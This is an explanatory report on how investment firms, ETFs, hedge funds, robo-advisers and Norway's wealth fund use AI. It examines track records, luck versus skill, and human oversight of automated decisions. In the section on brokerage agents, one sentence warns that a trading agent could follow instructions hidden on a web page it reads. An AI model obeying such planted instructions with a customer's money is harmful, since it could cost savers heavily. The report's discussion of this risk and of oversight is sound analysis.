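Funds that used AI to predict values tended to buy what had become cheap, while funds that used it to follow sentiment sold as sentiment worsened. So what a fund uses AI for may matter more than whether it uses AI. Leung and colleagues warn that prospectuses may be inaccurate and that people still make some of these funds' decisions. Monthly data would also miss most of an episode like August 2007, when the simulated strategy lost money and regained most of it within a week.

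### AlphaGPT

Firms' models can also converge if the firms ask similar language models for ideas. Man Group's quant unit, Man Numeric, has built a system called AlphaGPT that proposes signals, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. People review the results, and an investment committee decides which signals the firm will trade. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the committee had approved dozens of its signals.

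At this level of delegation, the machine proposes a signal and a person approves it. People can review signals better than a stream of 500 trades a day, because they have time to read the code and ask why a pattern should last. They can also reject a signal before any money depends on it, when they aren't frightened by a loss.

However, the committee can't see what rival firms' systems have proposed. A signal can have correct code, a sensible explanation and good test results even when fifty other funds are about to trade it. Man Group can compare a new signal with its existing ones and with public measures of crowding, but those measures will show the overlap only after other funds have started trading.

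## The investment record of AI-run funds and language-model traders

Man Group's committee uses tests on past data to decide whether to approve a signal, and clients use past returns to decide whether to give a machine more money. Both can mistake luck for skill. Most AI-run funds are young, small or both, so it helps to work out how long a record has to be before it is good evidence of skill.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

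Take a fund that beats cash by 5% a year on average with volatility of 10%, which is a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. In any single year, luck can easily swamp the 5%. Over several years good and bad luck partly cancel, and the typical error in the average shrinks to 10% divided by the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average return by this error gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

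By convention, a t of 2 counts as fairly good evidence of skill, because a fund with no skill would reach it only about once in 44 tries. With average luck, a fund with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach it, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. About half of such funds would still be below 2 after 16 years, and a fund would need about 32 years for an 80% chance of reaching it.

A true ratio of 1 takes four years, and a ratio of 3 takes about five months. Very fast traders sometimes reach ratios that high because they make many small, nearly independent bets, but funds that hold a few dozen stocks for months rarely do. The formula also works for alpha if the ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of alpha.

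### ETFs that pick shares with AI

The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) opened in October 2017 and has one of the longest records of any AI stock-picker sold to the public. According to its issuer, Amplify ETFs, a model built by EquBot analyses news, social media, analysts' reports and financial statements for thousands of American companies. The model's choices make up an index that changes monthly, and the fund tracks it. The fund held 161 companies in November 2026.

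AIEQ is therefore a passive fund that tracks an index whose shares an AI selects. It does not try to beat the index or move into safer assets when markets fall, according to MutualFunds.com's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*. People designed the model, and the fund's advisers run the fund and can close it, but its stated method leaves them little room to reject individual shares.

The fund's holdings can change a lot within months. Around June 2026, Nvidia was the largest holding, at 7.4% of the fund, according to ETF Database's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*. By November, Nvidia had dropped out of the top ten, and American Express was the largest at 8.7%.

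AIEQ returned 9.4% a year from its launch to the end of October 2026, after its 0.75% annual fee. By the end of 2025, $100 invested in AIEQ at launch had grown to about $209, while the S&P 500's calendar-year returns, including dividends, would have turned $100 into about $306. The AIEQ investment was worth $225 by October 2026, and the index would have had to lose more than a quarter of its value in 2026 to fall to that level. In early June the S&P 500 was up 11% for the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AIQ Turned $10,000 Into $13,400 in Six Months as AI Chips Soared* (2026).

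AIEQ has beaten the average fund in its category. ETF Database reports that it returned 19.1% a year over three years, against a category average of 14.3%, and 6.6% a year over five years, against 4.7%. But the S&P 500 returned roughly 14% a year over those five years, and a saver could have bought a fund tracking it for a much lower fee.

The fund has trailed the index by about five percentage points a year since launch. If the gap between them typically varied by ten points from year to year, the t-statistic would be only about −1.5. The model may have been unlucky, but its nine-year record provides no evidence that it should manage more capital. Investors have not given it much, and the fund had $110.8 million in November 2026.

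The Korean company Qraft's QRFT fund chose large American companies by five well-known factors: quality, value, size, low risk and momentum. Tuckwell wrote in *Qraft ditches Mirae Asset for Exchange Traded Concepts, with new AI listing* that software measured the companies' exposure to these factors over five years, and that the fund expected to hold about 300 companies. Tuckwell thought "multi-factor ETF" might have been a better name for the fund.

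Its sister fund AMOM buys shares that have done well recently. According to ETF Database's *AMOM insight report*, the software looks for the past period, between 3 and 36 months, that would have worked best for picking winners. It then ranks shares by their return over that period, after removing the part that market, size and value effects explain. The AI therefore chooses the length of the period within a strategy that people chose.

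AMOM gained 42% in the year to 4 June 2026, compared with 27% for the S&P 500. Over five years, according to MyPlanIQ's *QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap Momentum ETF*, it made 12.2% a year, a little less than the index. The good year doesn't show that the AI helped, because AI companies were among the market's recent winners and any momentum fund would have tended to own them. The fairest benchmark would be an ordinary momentum fund with a fixed window.

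According to ETF Central's *QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap Momentum ETF*, AMOM was up 22.8% for 2026 by 8 September, but investors had withdrawn a net $7 million, leaving $22.4 million in 50 holdings. A 0.75% fee on those assets brings in about $168,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one engineer.

Several of Qraft's funds have closed. Exchange Traded Concepts (2024), the funds' adviser, announced in January 2024 that two of them would close, and in June 2026 that QRFT would too. The adviser recommended closing QRFT and the trustees approved it, without citing performance, according to AllMind AI's *Exchange Traded Concepts to Close and Liquidate QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap*. When CXO Advisory reviewed ten ETFs that use AI to pick assets, only eight were still available.

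When failed funds drop out of a database, the average return of those that remain overstates how well the whole group did. If five funds return 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, the average is 8%. If the two worst close and are removed, the average rises to 10%, although no fund's return has improved. *AI Caramba*, Zweig's Wall Street Journal column, called the group's performance "a mixed bag" even with most of the failures excluded.

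Newer ETFs use language models. Fortune (2024) reported that one, launched by Intelligent Alpha in 2024, uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as an investment committee, and that people give them financial data and an investment philosophy to follow. The fund was called Intelligent Livermore, after a famous trader, until September 2025.

In the fund described by ETF Database's *GPT insight report* (2026), an analyst sets the portfolio's structure, the concentration limits and the trading strategies that serve as inspiration. The AI identifies four to six market trends, and three models choose 20 to 30 shares that fit them. The fund puts equal amounts into each share and rebalances quarterly. The language models therefore choose which companies to buy, but their confidence in a forecast doesn't affect the size of the position. With two years of history, the fund would need a Sharpe ratio of about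 1.4 for its t-statistic to reach 2.

### Systematic and discretionary hedge funds

Hedge funds offer a longer record, though most of it comes from older kinds of model. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared the after-fee returns of more than 9,000 hedge funds between 1996 and 2014. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. They included funds that had since closed, which reduces survivorship bias.

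They then subtracted what each group would have earned from known risks, such as holding shares or bonds. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, using the formula above and about 18.6 years of data.

| Type of fund | Risk-adjusted return a year | Volatility | Ratio | Approximate t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 | 1.4 |
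| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 | 1.1 |

The systematic funds earned slightly higher returns for the risk they took, but the differences were small and no group's t-statistic quite reached 2. Harvey and colleagues concluded that investors' distrust of systematic funds was unjustified, which is a weaker claim than that these funds perform better. Results varied so much within each group that choosing the right fund seemed about as important as choosing the right type.

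The adjustments matter a lot for macro funds. Of the 4.9%, 3.2 points are a credit for behaving like an option that usually loses money but pays off in turbulent markets. Harvey and colleagues also did not subtract returns from simple trend-following in futures, because it wasn't well documented in 1996. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so subtracting those returns would probably have reduced their lead. All four researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, or had recently done so.

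A later study by António Freitas Miguel and Yihao Cheng, reported by Oninvest, found that quant funds had no lasting advantage over funds run by people. It covered 3,915 American equity mutual funds between 2000 and 2019, of which 217 were quant funds. Quant funds near the bottom of the performance rankings tended to stay there, while those that reached the top tended to fall back, and did so more sharply than funds run by people. One would expect this if rivals copy a successful model and erode its advantage.

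Newer machine-learning funds, such as Bridgewater's, have had little time to change this picture.

### Numerai and funds with almost no staff

The San Francisco hedge fund Numerai gets many of its forecasts from outsiders through a tournament. Anyone can download its market data, with company names and the meaning of each variable hidden, and train a model on it. Participants submit predictions for thousands of shares and can stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on them. They earn more of the currency if the predictions turn out well and lose part of their stake if the predictions turn out badly.

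Numerai combines the predictions into one forecast, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. If three participants stake 600, 300 and 100 coins on scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same share, the combined score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. The firm's system then turns the combined scores into positions. A participant who keeps staking on bad predictions loses coins and therefore influence, so Numerai doesn't have to judge each model itself.

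Outside AI agents can now research, build models and submit predictions to Numerai on their own, and have done so in more than 100,000 sessions, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. If many of those agents run on the same few language models, Numerai may be receiving far fewer independent predictions than entries.

Numerai managed more than $900 million in early December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier. The company's announcement did not give returns, so some or all of the growth may have come from new client money. Numerai plans to stop taking new investors at $1 billion. Funds usually set such limits because larger orders move prices against them, so even a strong record with $1 billion would not show that the same models could perform as well with $10 billion.

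Standard Signal, a New York start-up, presents itself in Y Combinator's *Standard Signal* as a hedge fund whose AI does everything from research to placing the trade. Michael Royzen founded it in 2026, and Y Combinator lists a team of one. According to Knab's *No human in the loop* (2026), the fund reports a Sharpe ratio above 3 and is opening to outside investors.

A ratio of 3 sustained for six months would give a t-statistic of about 2.1, but about one skill-free fund in 60 would do at least that well by chance. If 100 people started such funds, the chance that at least one could truthfully advertise a ratio above 3 would be better than 80%, and the others would be unlikely to publicize their results. An investor would also want to know whether the figure comes from real trades after costs, how much money was at stake, and whether an outside auditor has checked it. One employee can't review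 many trades, so "no human in the loop" may describe the fund's staffing as much as its technology.

Brian Kelly, founder of the one-man firm Bracket22, trades only his own money. He uses four AI agents but makes the final decisions himself. One agent handles quantitative strategies, one handles technical signals, one challenges the others' reasoning and one coordinates them. Kelly puts the yearly cost at $30,000 to $40,000, compared with about $5 million at his previous fund, but publishes no returns, according to 华尔街见闻's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金*.

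Savings like that could justify delegating to a machine even if it invests no better than a human manager. Cutting costs by $5 million a year is worth five percentage points to a $100 million fund, more than most managers' alpha, but only 0.05 points to a $10 billion fund, so the argument is much stronger for small funds. Clients benefit only if the manager passes on the saving, and AIEQ and AMOM still charge 0.75%.

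### Language models as traders

Researchers can test an older trading rule on twenty years of prices. Testing a language model this way risks look-ahead bias, in which information from after the trade influences the decision. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to invest as if it were January 2023. Even if the prompt contains only news from 2022, the model may favour Nvidia because its training text included thousands of articles about the company's later rise. The test would then overstate the model's forecasting ability.

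Hiding company names and dates reduces look-ahead bias, though a model may still recognise a company from its accounts. Testing only on the period after the model's training data ends is safer, but that period is usually short, which makes it harder to rule out luck.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing system called FINSABER and used it to run language-model trading strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares. Earlier studies had mostly tested a few shares over short periods, and most of the advantage they reported disappeared in the larger test. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose, so they fell behind simply holding the shares, and too aggressive when markets fell. Look-ahead bias should have helped the strategies, so their poor results are stronger evidence against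 them. But the language models they used are now well out of date.

The start-up Nof1 avoided the bias in its Alpha Arena contest by having language models trade live. In October 2025 it gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the same instructions and data. After 17 days Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between about 30% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most. In a later round with American shares, an experimental version of Grok performed best.

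The winners' returns from the first round are almost no evidence of skill. Over 17 days, a trader needs an annualized Sharpe ratio above 9 for the t-statistic to reach 2. If each of six traders had an even chance of making money and their results were independent, at least one would make money 98% of the time. The losses are slightly more informative, because a trader who loses more than half of $10,000 in 17 days has taken risks that few clients would accept, whether or not the forecasts were good.

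In a more recent test, a strategy beat the market with little sign of skill. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) reports that Steven Edwards had a language model pick shares as 100 investor characters, each with its own philosophy, and combined their choices. The test used only the period after the model's training data ended. The portfolio returned 29.5% a year, with alpha of 9.65% after adjusting for standard risk factors.

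But the characters hardly disagreed. Twenty-five of them produced 88% of the whole group's selection, and a plain request with no character overlapped with it by 92%. Funds that give the same model different philosophies may therefore end up with nearly the same portfolio. The characters mostly chose very large technology companies, which happened to rise sharply during the test, so QuantPedia attributes the outperformance to good timing. The standard factors don't include one for giant companies that benefit from enthusiasm about AI, so a bet on those companies can show up as alpha.

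### Testing many strategies makes luck look like skill

All these calculations assume that the researcher tested only one strategy. A researcher who tries 100 worthless strategies has about a 90% chance of finding at least one with a t-statistic above 2. Among 1,000 independent worthless strategies, the best will typically have a t-statistic of about 3.2. On ten years of past data, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which is enough to impress most investors.

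A researcher can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 1,000 strategies at 5%, the threshold for t has to rise from 2 to about 3.9. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would then need about 60 years of data to pass, so the stricter test rejects many strategies that work.

AI agents make the problem worse because they can write and test a thousand ideas with little effort. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, says in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* that AI-generated signals often boost results in simulations but "do not add anywhere near as much in live trading". He has seen this even with corrections for multiple tests and safeguards against look-ahead bias. One reason may be that researchers rarely know how many tests were run. If an agent reads about a pattern that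 other people found by searching the same prices, those people's failed attempts should be counted as tests too.

A client can ask a fund how many strategies it tried before choosing the one it is selling, and when it fixed the final version. Returns from after that date are much better evidence than the back-test. They are harder to use for AI funds, which keep replacing their models. A fund that switches to a new language model every six months could have a 16-year record produced by 32 different models, none of which would manage a new client's money.

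## Robo-advisers for retail savers

Savers have put far more money into simple algorithms than into AI stock-picking funds such as AIEQ. Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, invests almost 500 times as much as AIEQ, and its standard portfolios don't depend on predicting which companies will do well. The first robo-advisers, including Wealthfront and Betterment, appeared after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou's *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2020).

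### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Services differ in the details, but most work roughly like this:

1. The saver answers questions about age, income, goals, when they will need the money, and how they would react if the portfolio lost a fifth of its value.
2. A formula turns the answers into a risk score.
3. The score determines a target mix of funds from a fixed list, usually cheap index funds or ETFs.
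4. The software buys the funds and checks regularly whether the mix has drifted.
5. If it has drifted far enough, the software trades back to the target.
6. Some services also sell funds that have fallen, to reduce the saver's tax bill.

Suppose a saver has $10,000 and a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the software trades when the mix is more than five percentage points off. Shares then rise by 25% and bonds don't move.

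| | Shares | Bonds | Percentage in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $6,000 | $4,000 | 60% |
| After the rise | $7,500 | $4,000 | 65.2% |
| After rebalancing | $6,900 | $4,600 | 60% |

The software sells $600 of shares and buys $600 of bonds. If shares had risen by only 20%, they would have made up 64.3% of the portfolio and the software would have done nothing. If the saver had paid in $1,000 after the 25% rise, the software could have put it all into bonds, which would have restored the 60/40 mix exactly without selling anything or creating a taxable gain.

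Selling investments at a loss can let a saver defer tax. Suppose a fund bought for $10,000 falls to $8,000. The software sells it and buys a similar fund, so the saver stays invested and can set the $2,000 loss against gains elsewhere. (American tax rules disallow the loss if the replacement is almost identical.) At a tax rate of 15%, this saves $300 now. But the new fund cost only $8,000, so if it recovers to $10,000 and the saver sells, they owe $300 in tax on that gain. The main benefit is that the saver can invest the $300 in the meantime.

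### What people decide

Once a saver has accepted the plan, most robo-advisers trade without asking again, but they have little room to do anything unexpected. Vanguard's service, which combines software with human advisers, assigns each client to one of five "glide paths", schedules for changing the mix of investments as a goal gets closer. It checks portfolios every quarter and trades only if they are far from their target mix (Rossi and Utkus, 2024, *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*).

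Staff make the most important decisions when they write the questions, decide how to score the answers, choose the funds and set the return assumptions. Under the textbook sizing formula, with bonds as the safe asset, a saver with risk aversion of 2 gets 60% in shares if the firm expects shares to beat bonds by 4.8% a year with volatility of 20%. If the firm's investment committee lowers its forecast to 4%, the saver's target drops to 50%. A firm with $10 billion from savers like this would then sell $1 billion of shares, even though the savers' risk aversion had not changed.

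### Assets and departures

Wealthfront had $101 billion on its platform in September 2026 (Lambe, 2026, *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits*). Almost half of that was probably cash, because in June the company reported $44.8 billion in cash accounts and $54.3 billion in investment accounts, for 1.49 million clients (Wealthfront, 2026).

Canada's Wealthsimple (2026) reported 169.2 billion Canadian dollars in assets and 3.8 million clients for the third quarter, but it also offers chequing accounts and other products. InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* lists Vanguard's service as the largest in the United States at the end of 2020, with $212 billion. Rossi and Utkus put Schwab's service at $37 billion and Betterment at $16 billion in early 2019, but both figures are now badly out of date.

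Robo-advisers find it hard to earn much from small accounts. Wealthfront's investment assets come to about $36,000 per client. The adviser and commentator Michael Kitces, quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2022), put the typical robo-adviser's fee at about 0.25%. That would bring in about $91 a year from such an account, which leaves little to pay for phone support.

This probably helps explain why several providers have left. Wealthsimple sold its American accounts to Betterment in 2021. Goldman Sachs launched a robo-adviser, Marcus Invest, the same year and transferred its accounts to Betterment in 2024. JPMorgan also closed its automated service that year.

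### Who gains

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studies a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. Unlike services such as Wealthfront, it dealt in individual shares and left the decision to the client. It loaded the shares a client already owned, could add up to 15 heavily traded ones, and used three years of prices to find the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. The client could then place all the trades with one click.

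A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because people who try such a tool may have been about to change their investments anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues' 2018 working paper therefore also uses the brokerage's phone records from days when its human advisers rang clients to promote the tool. The paper compares clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up that day. If the first group added three shares on average and the second added one, the estimated effect would be two shares. This is a better test, but everyone in the first group agreed to try the tool, while some of those who missed the call would have refused.

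In the before-and-after comparison, clients who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten ended up with fewer stocks, traded more and earned no better returns. Average trading fees rose by about 15%, but the increase was clear only among clients who were already diversified. The tendency to sell winners and hold on to losers fell in all groups, by about 30% on average.

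The phone-call comparison confirmed that clients with few shares bought more of them, but not that their portfolios became less volatile. Lower volatility is the main reason to diversify. The tool also tended to favour shares that had risen over the previous three years, so returns may have improved partly because those shares happened to keep rising.

Evidence on services that trade automatically is more encouraging. Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before they signed up between 2015 and 2017.

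| Average client | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Cash and money market funds | 19% | 2% |
| Annual fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The clients' estimated Sharpe ratios rose by 16%, mainly because their portfolios became less risky. Clients also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450. Fund fees fell, but the service charges up to 0.30%, so total fees for a client with $400,000 would rise from about $920 to $1,600 a year.

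Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose to sign up. Their benchmark is a world share index, which favours broadly diversified funds. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

Reher and Sun (2019) found in *Automated Financial Management* that automated portfolios at a leading American robo-adviser were better diversified on average than portfolios people managed themselves. This comparison may overstate the robo-adviser's advantage, because people may keep their riskiest bets in the accounts they manage themselves.

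Most of these gains come from ordinary diversification. A saver could get much the same benefit from one cheap global fund of shares and bonds, without paying for advice, but many of these clients had not done that on their own.

### Schwab's cash

An allocation formula can also benefit the firm that wrote it. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, but its model portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

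Suppose a client has $50,000, of which 12%, or $6,000, is in cash. If the bank pays 0.5% on the cash and lends it at 3%, it makes $150 a year. That is 0.3% of the portfolio, about as much as an ordinary advisory fee. If the client's other investments return 6%, keeping the $6,000 in cash instead of investing it in them reduces the client's earnings by $330 a year.

In the software, a requirement to hold at least 12% in cash is one more constraint. An optimiser will find the best portfolio that meets it, so the code can work perfectly even if a client can't tell why the cash is there.

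Between 2015 and 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their robo-adviser portfolios held, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Yet Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. The SEC's order, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, found that Schwab had set the amounts in advance so that its bank would earn at least a minimum sum.

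In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. This included about $52 million in repaid profit and interest and a $135 million penalty. Kitces calculated that the total equalled a typical robo-adviser's annual revenue on $75 billion of assets.

Schwab said its robo-advice portfolios were meant to help clients through volatile markets, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. Holding cash can help with this, but Vanguard's service cut its clients' average cash holding to 2%.

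The settlement concerned what Schwab had told clients and did not ban the arrangement. Schwab now states that its bank earns income on the cash in each portfolio, and according to its disclosure document, the transfer of cash to that bank is a mandatory part of the programme.

### Betterment's pause

Staff can also override the software for every client at once. On 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the EU, Betterment held back all trades until about 11:45, more than two hours after the American market opened. It managed almost $5 billion at the time, according to American Banker.

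Betterment already had a written rule against trading in the first half hour of the day, which it said had protected clients in the flash crash of August 2015. This time, staff who had watched the markets overnight extended the wait. A spokesman told ThinkAdvisor (2016) that trading resumed once bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell, had returned to acceptable levels. If the spread widens from 0.02% to 0.5%, a client who sells $10,000 of an ETF loses about $25 to the spread instead of $1.

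Wealthfront, SigFig and FutureAdvisor kept trading, according to *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (InvestmentNews, 2016). Kitces pointed out that most of the market's fall came in the first 30 minutes, when Betterment would not have traded anyway. After that the market was flat, so the extra delay probably made little difference to the prices clients got, apart from the spread.

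This override was relatively modest. It delayed trades without changing anyone's target portfolio, and staff had a specific reason to think that trading was temporarily expensive. But it stopped clients from acting on their own decisions, such as buying while prices were low. Betterment emailed the financial advisers who used its platform but did not tell its retail clients, though its client agreement allowed for interruptions in volatile markets. It would not say how much volatility would trigger another pause.

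Clients of Vanguard's service had to phone an adviser to trade, and calls that day were 70% above forecast. Advisers could try to calm nervous clients, but would place the trade if they insisted.

### AI agents with access to a brokerage account

Savers can ask language models for much broader advice than robo-advisers offer. A robo-adviser gives savers a questionnaire and recommends one of a limited set of portfolios. A chatbot can discuss whether to pay off a mortgage before investing, or what to do with shares from an employer, and it may recommend anything from an index fund to a single cryptocurrency. This helps people whose problems a questionnaire doesn't cover, but no compliance department can check all the chatbot's possible answers in advance.

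Brokers have started to let the software trade as well. Robinhood, an American online broker, listed agentic trading among 17 new products on its third-quarter results call, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The others included round-the-clock share trading and perpetual futures, which are derivatives with no expiry date that people often trade with borrowed money. If an agent could use all of these, it could lose a customer a lot of money overnight.

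When an agent connects to a customer's account, the broker could let it only read the account, require the customer to approve each order, or let it trade within limits without approval.

Research on robo-advisers gives some support to letting software trade automatically. Rossi and Utkus argue that this is crucial for advice to work, and cite a study in which very few German households followed beneficial advice. The Indian tool left the decision to clients, and only about 38% of those with one or two shares held more shares after using it.

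But those studies tested advice that few economists would dispute, such as owning shares in more than two companies. An agent is less predictable. A faulty robo-adviser might buy too many bonds, while an agent could put everything into one company or follow instructions hidden on a web page it reads. Approval is therefore more valuable for agents, provided that customers read what they approve, which many may not do. During the market fall of August 2015, only about a third of Wealthfront's clients logged in, its spokeswoman told American Banker. Approving twenty trades with one click is also a weak check.

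Limits that the broker enforces would protect inattentive customers better. If an agent could trade at most $500 a day and could not use derivatives or borrowed money, a customer who checked the account once a month would find that it had traded at most about $10,500, whatever had gone wrong.

A broker that earns more when customers trade more has little reason to encourage tight limits on trading. The Indian tool led well-diversified clients to pay more in fees for no better returns, and an agent that trades every day could make this much worse. Savers who rely on the same few models may also own the same shares, much as Edwards's 100 investor characters did.

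## Pension and sovereign wealth funds using generative AI

The people who invest pensions and national reserves may use language models every day, so savers can depend on these models without using them themselves. The best-documented case is Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that invests the state's oil and gas revenue. Its fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner (about $2.1 trillion) at the end of 2025. It holds stakes in around 7,200 companies and owns about 1.5% of all listed shares, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*.

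Funds like this can also be patient. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) rarely has to sell, so it can "buy when others must sell", according to *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028. Such an investor can help stop a spiral of forced selling like the one in August 2007. If several of these funds used similar AI tools and sold shares in the same companies at once, markets would lose some of that protection.

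Large public funds hire outside managers as well as choosing securities themselves. GIC, which invests part of Singapore's reserves, plans to put another $30 billion into macro, quantitative and multi-strategy hedge funds over three years, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Singapore's GIC Adds $30 Bn to Hedge Funds While Widening AI Bets*. GIC doesn't disclose its size, but The Standard's *Singapore's GIC to invest another US$30 billion in hedge funds* cites an outside estimate of $936 billion, so the new money is about 3% of its assets. A fund whose own staff use AI only for summaries can still have billions of dollars invested by algorithms if it hires a firm that trades on models.

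### What NBIM's staff do with AI

About half of NBIM's roughly 700 employees write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). NBIM also has a dedicated AI team, which had ten members in October, according to digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

According to Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) *Strategy 25 close out report*, investment staff use AI models to research companies, test the case for an investment, prepare for meetings, gather news, predict changes to indexes, plan how to reinvest dividends and generate signals. Most of these uses help a person think, but signals can largely determine how much a fund buys. NBIM has not said how much money depends on signals from AI.

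Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, told Reuters that some firms have automated their investment decisions, but "We're not doing that." He said a long-term investor is under less pressure to do so. The exception he gave was AI that analyses when to trade, which helps reduce costs.

Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that agents will eventually make some limited decisions while staff monitor them, but that the tools still make too many errors for this. In *Strategy 28*, NBIM promises that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it", but also sets a target of halving manual processes. It can do both only if those processes involve little judgement.

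According to the plan, NBIM handles 49 million transactions a year, and 98% of them are automated. The automation seems to involve processing, such as settling trades, rather than choosing investments.

The finance ministry sets a benchmark index of 70% shares and 30% bonds, and the fund stays close to it, so neither staff nor software chooses most of the portfolio. At the end of 2025, NBIM expected its return to differ from the benchmark's by about 0.37 percentage points in a typical year, well within the limit of 1.25 points. On a fund this size, 0.37 points is about 79 billion kroner (almost $8 billion), which is more than all the money in Bridgewater's AI fund.

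### The 20% productivity claim

Tangen told parliament in May 2026 that AI had raised productivity by more than 20%, the fund's target (*Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). The figure came from an internal survey in which employees reported on their own usage. An earlier figure of 15% also came from internal polls, according to Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025).

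Employees had a reason to give high figures. Thomas Larsen, a portfolio manager at the fund, said Tangen once told a staff meeting to get on board with AI or "find a new place to work" (*Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*).

Nordseth (2026), in *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame*, reports that Anthropic's website quoted Tangen as saying Claude had saved the fund 213,000 working hours. If the fund saved those hours in one year, the total is about 313 hours for each of 680 employees, or 18% of a 1,700-hour working year. The figure may therefore be much the same survey result expressed in hours.

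A controlled test would be more convincing. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports that NBIM has built an assistant that drafts agendas for its roughly 3,200 yearly meetings with companies, which normally take about three hours each to prepare for. The fund could allow the assistant for a random half of the meetings, compare preparation times, and ask someone who doesn't know which group each agenda came from to rate them. Even if the assistant saved all three hours every time, it would save 9,600 hours a year, less than 5% of the 213,000.

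Trading costs are better evidence because they don't depend on employees' opinions. Tangen told parliament that they had fallen by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025. The close-out report also puts the reduction at about 30% but gives the amount as 5.8 billion. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because NBIM also reorganised its trading teams and did more large block trades, and market conditions improved.

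Saving staff time is worth much less to the fund than making better decisions. Its internal management costs are 0.023% of assets, or roughly 4.9 billion kroner a year. Cutting them by a fifth would save about 1 billion. In 2025 the fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points, which cost it more than 50 billion. Tangen mainly blamed property investments, so the shortfall is weak evidence for or against AI.

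### How the risk screen works

Since 2025, NBIM has used language models to check every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The fund buys shares in a company that it didn't own before.
2. The models search public information for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud.
3. If they find something, they search further and write a summary.
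4. Staff receive the assessment within 24 hours. They decide whether the problem matters financially and whether to do anything about it, such as selling the shares.

Norges Bank Investment Management says staff always review the information before making a decision. It also says it has several times sold its shares in a company before the wider market reacted, but it does not give the number of sales or the amount saved. According to King, another system, nicknamed "bad apples", screens all roughly 7,000 companies in the portfolio and flags risks for analysts to investigate.

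The fund's published results cover all of its risk monitoring, which combines AI with other sources. The last column below is calculated from the fund's 2025 figures.

| Process | Companies analysed | Sold or not bought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies entering the index | 423 | 17 | 4.0% |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Daily news monitoring | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
| Studies of particular risks | 281 | 22 | 7.8% |

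NBIM screens every company in its portfolio and benchmark each quarter, but it analysed only 695 through this process in 2025. About nine in ten of the companies it owns presumably received no closer analysis this way.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

At NBIM, a person decides what to do about a flagged company. The software has already decided which companies that person will consider.

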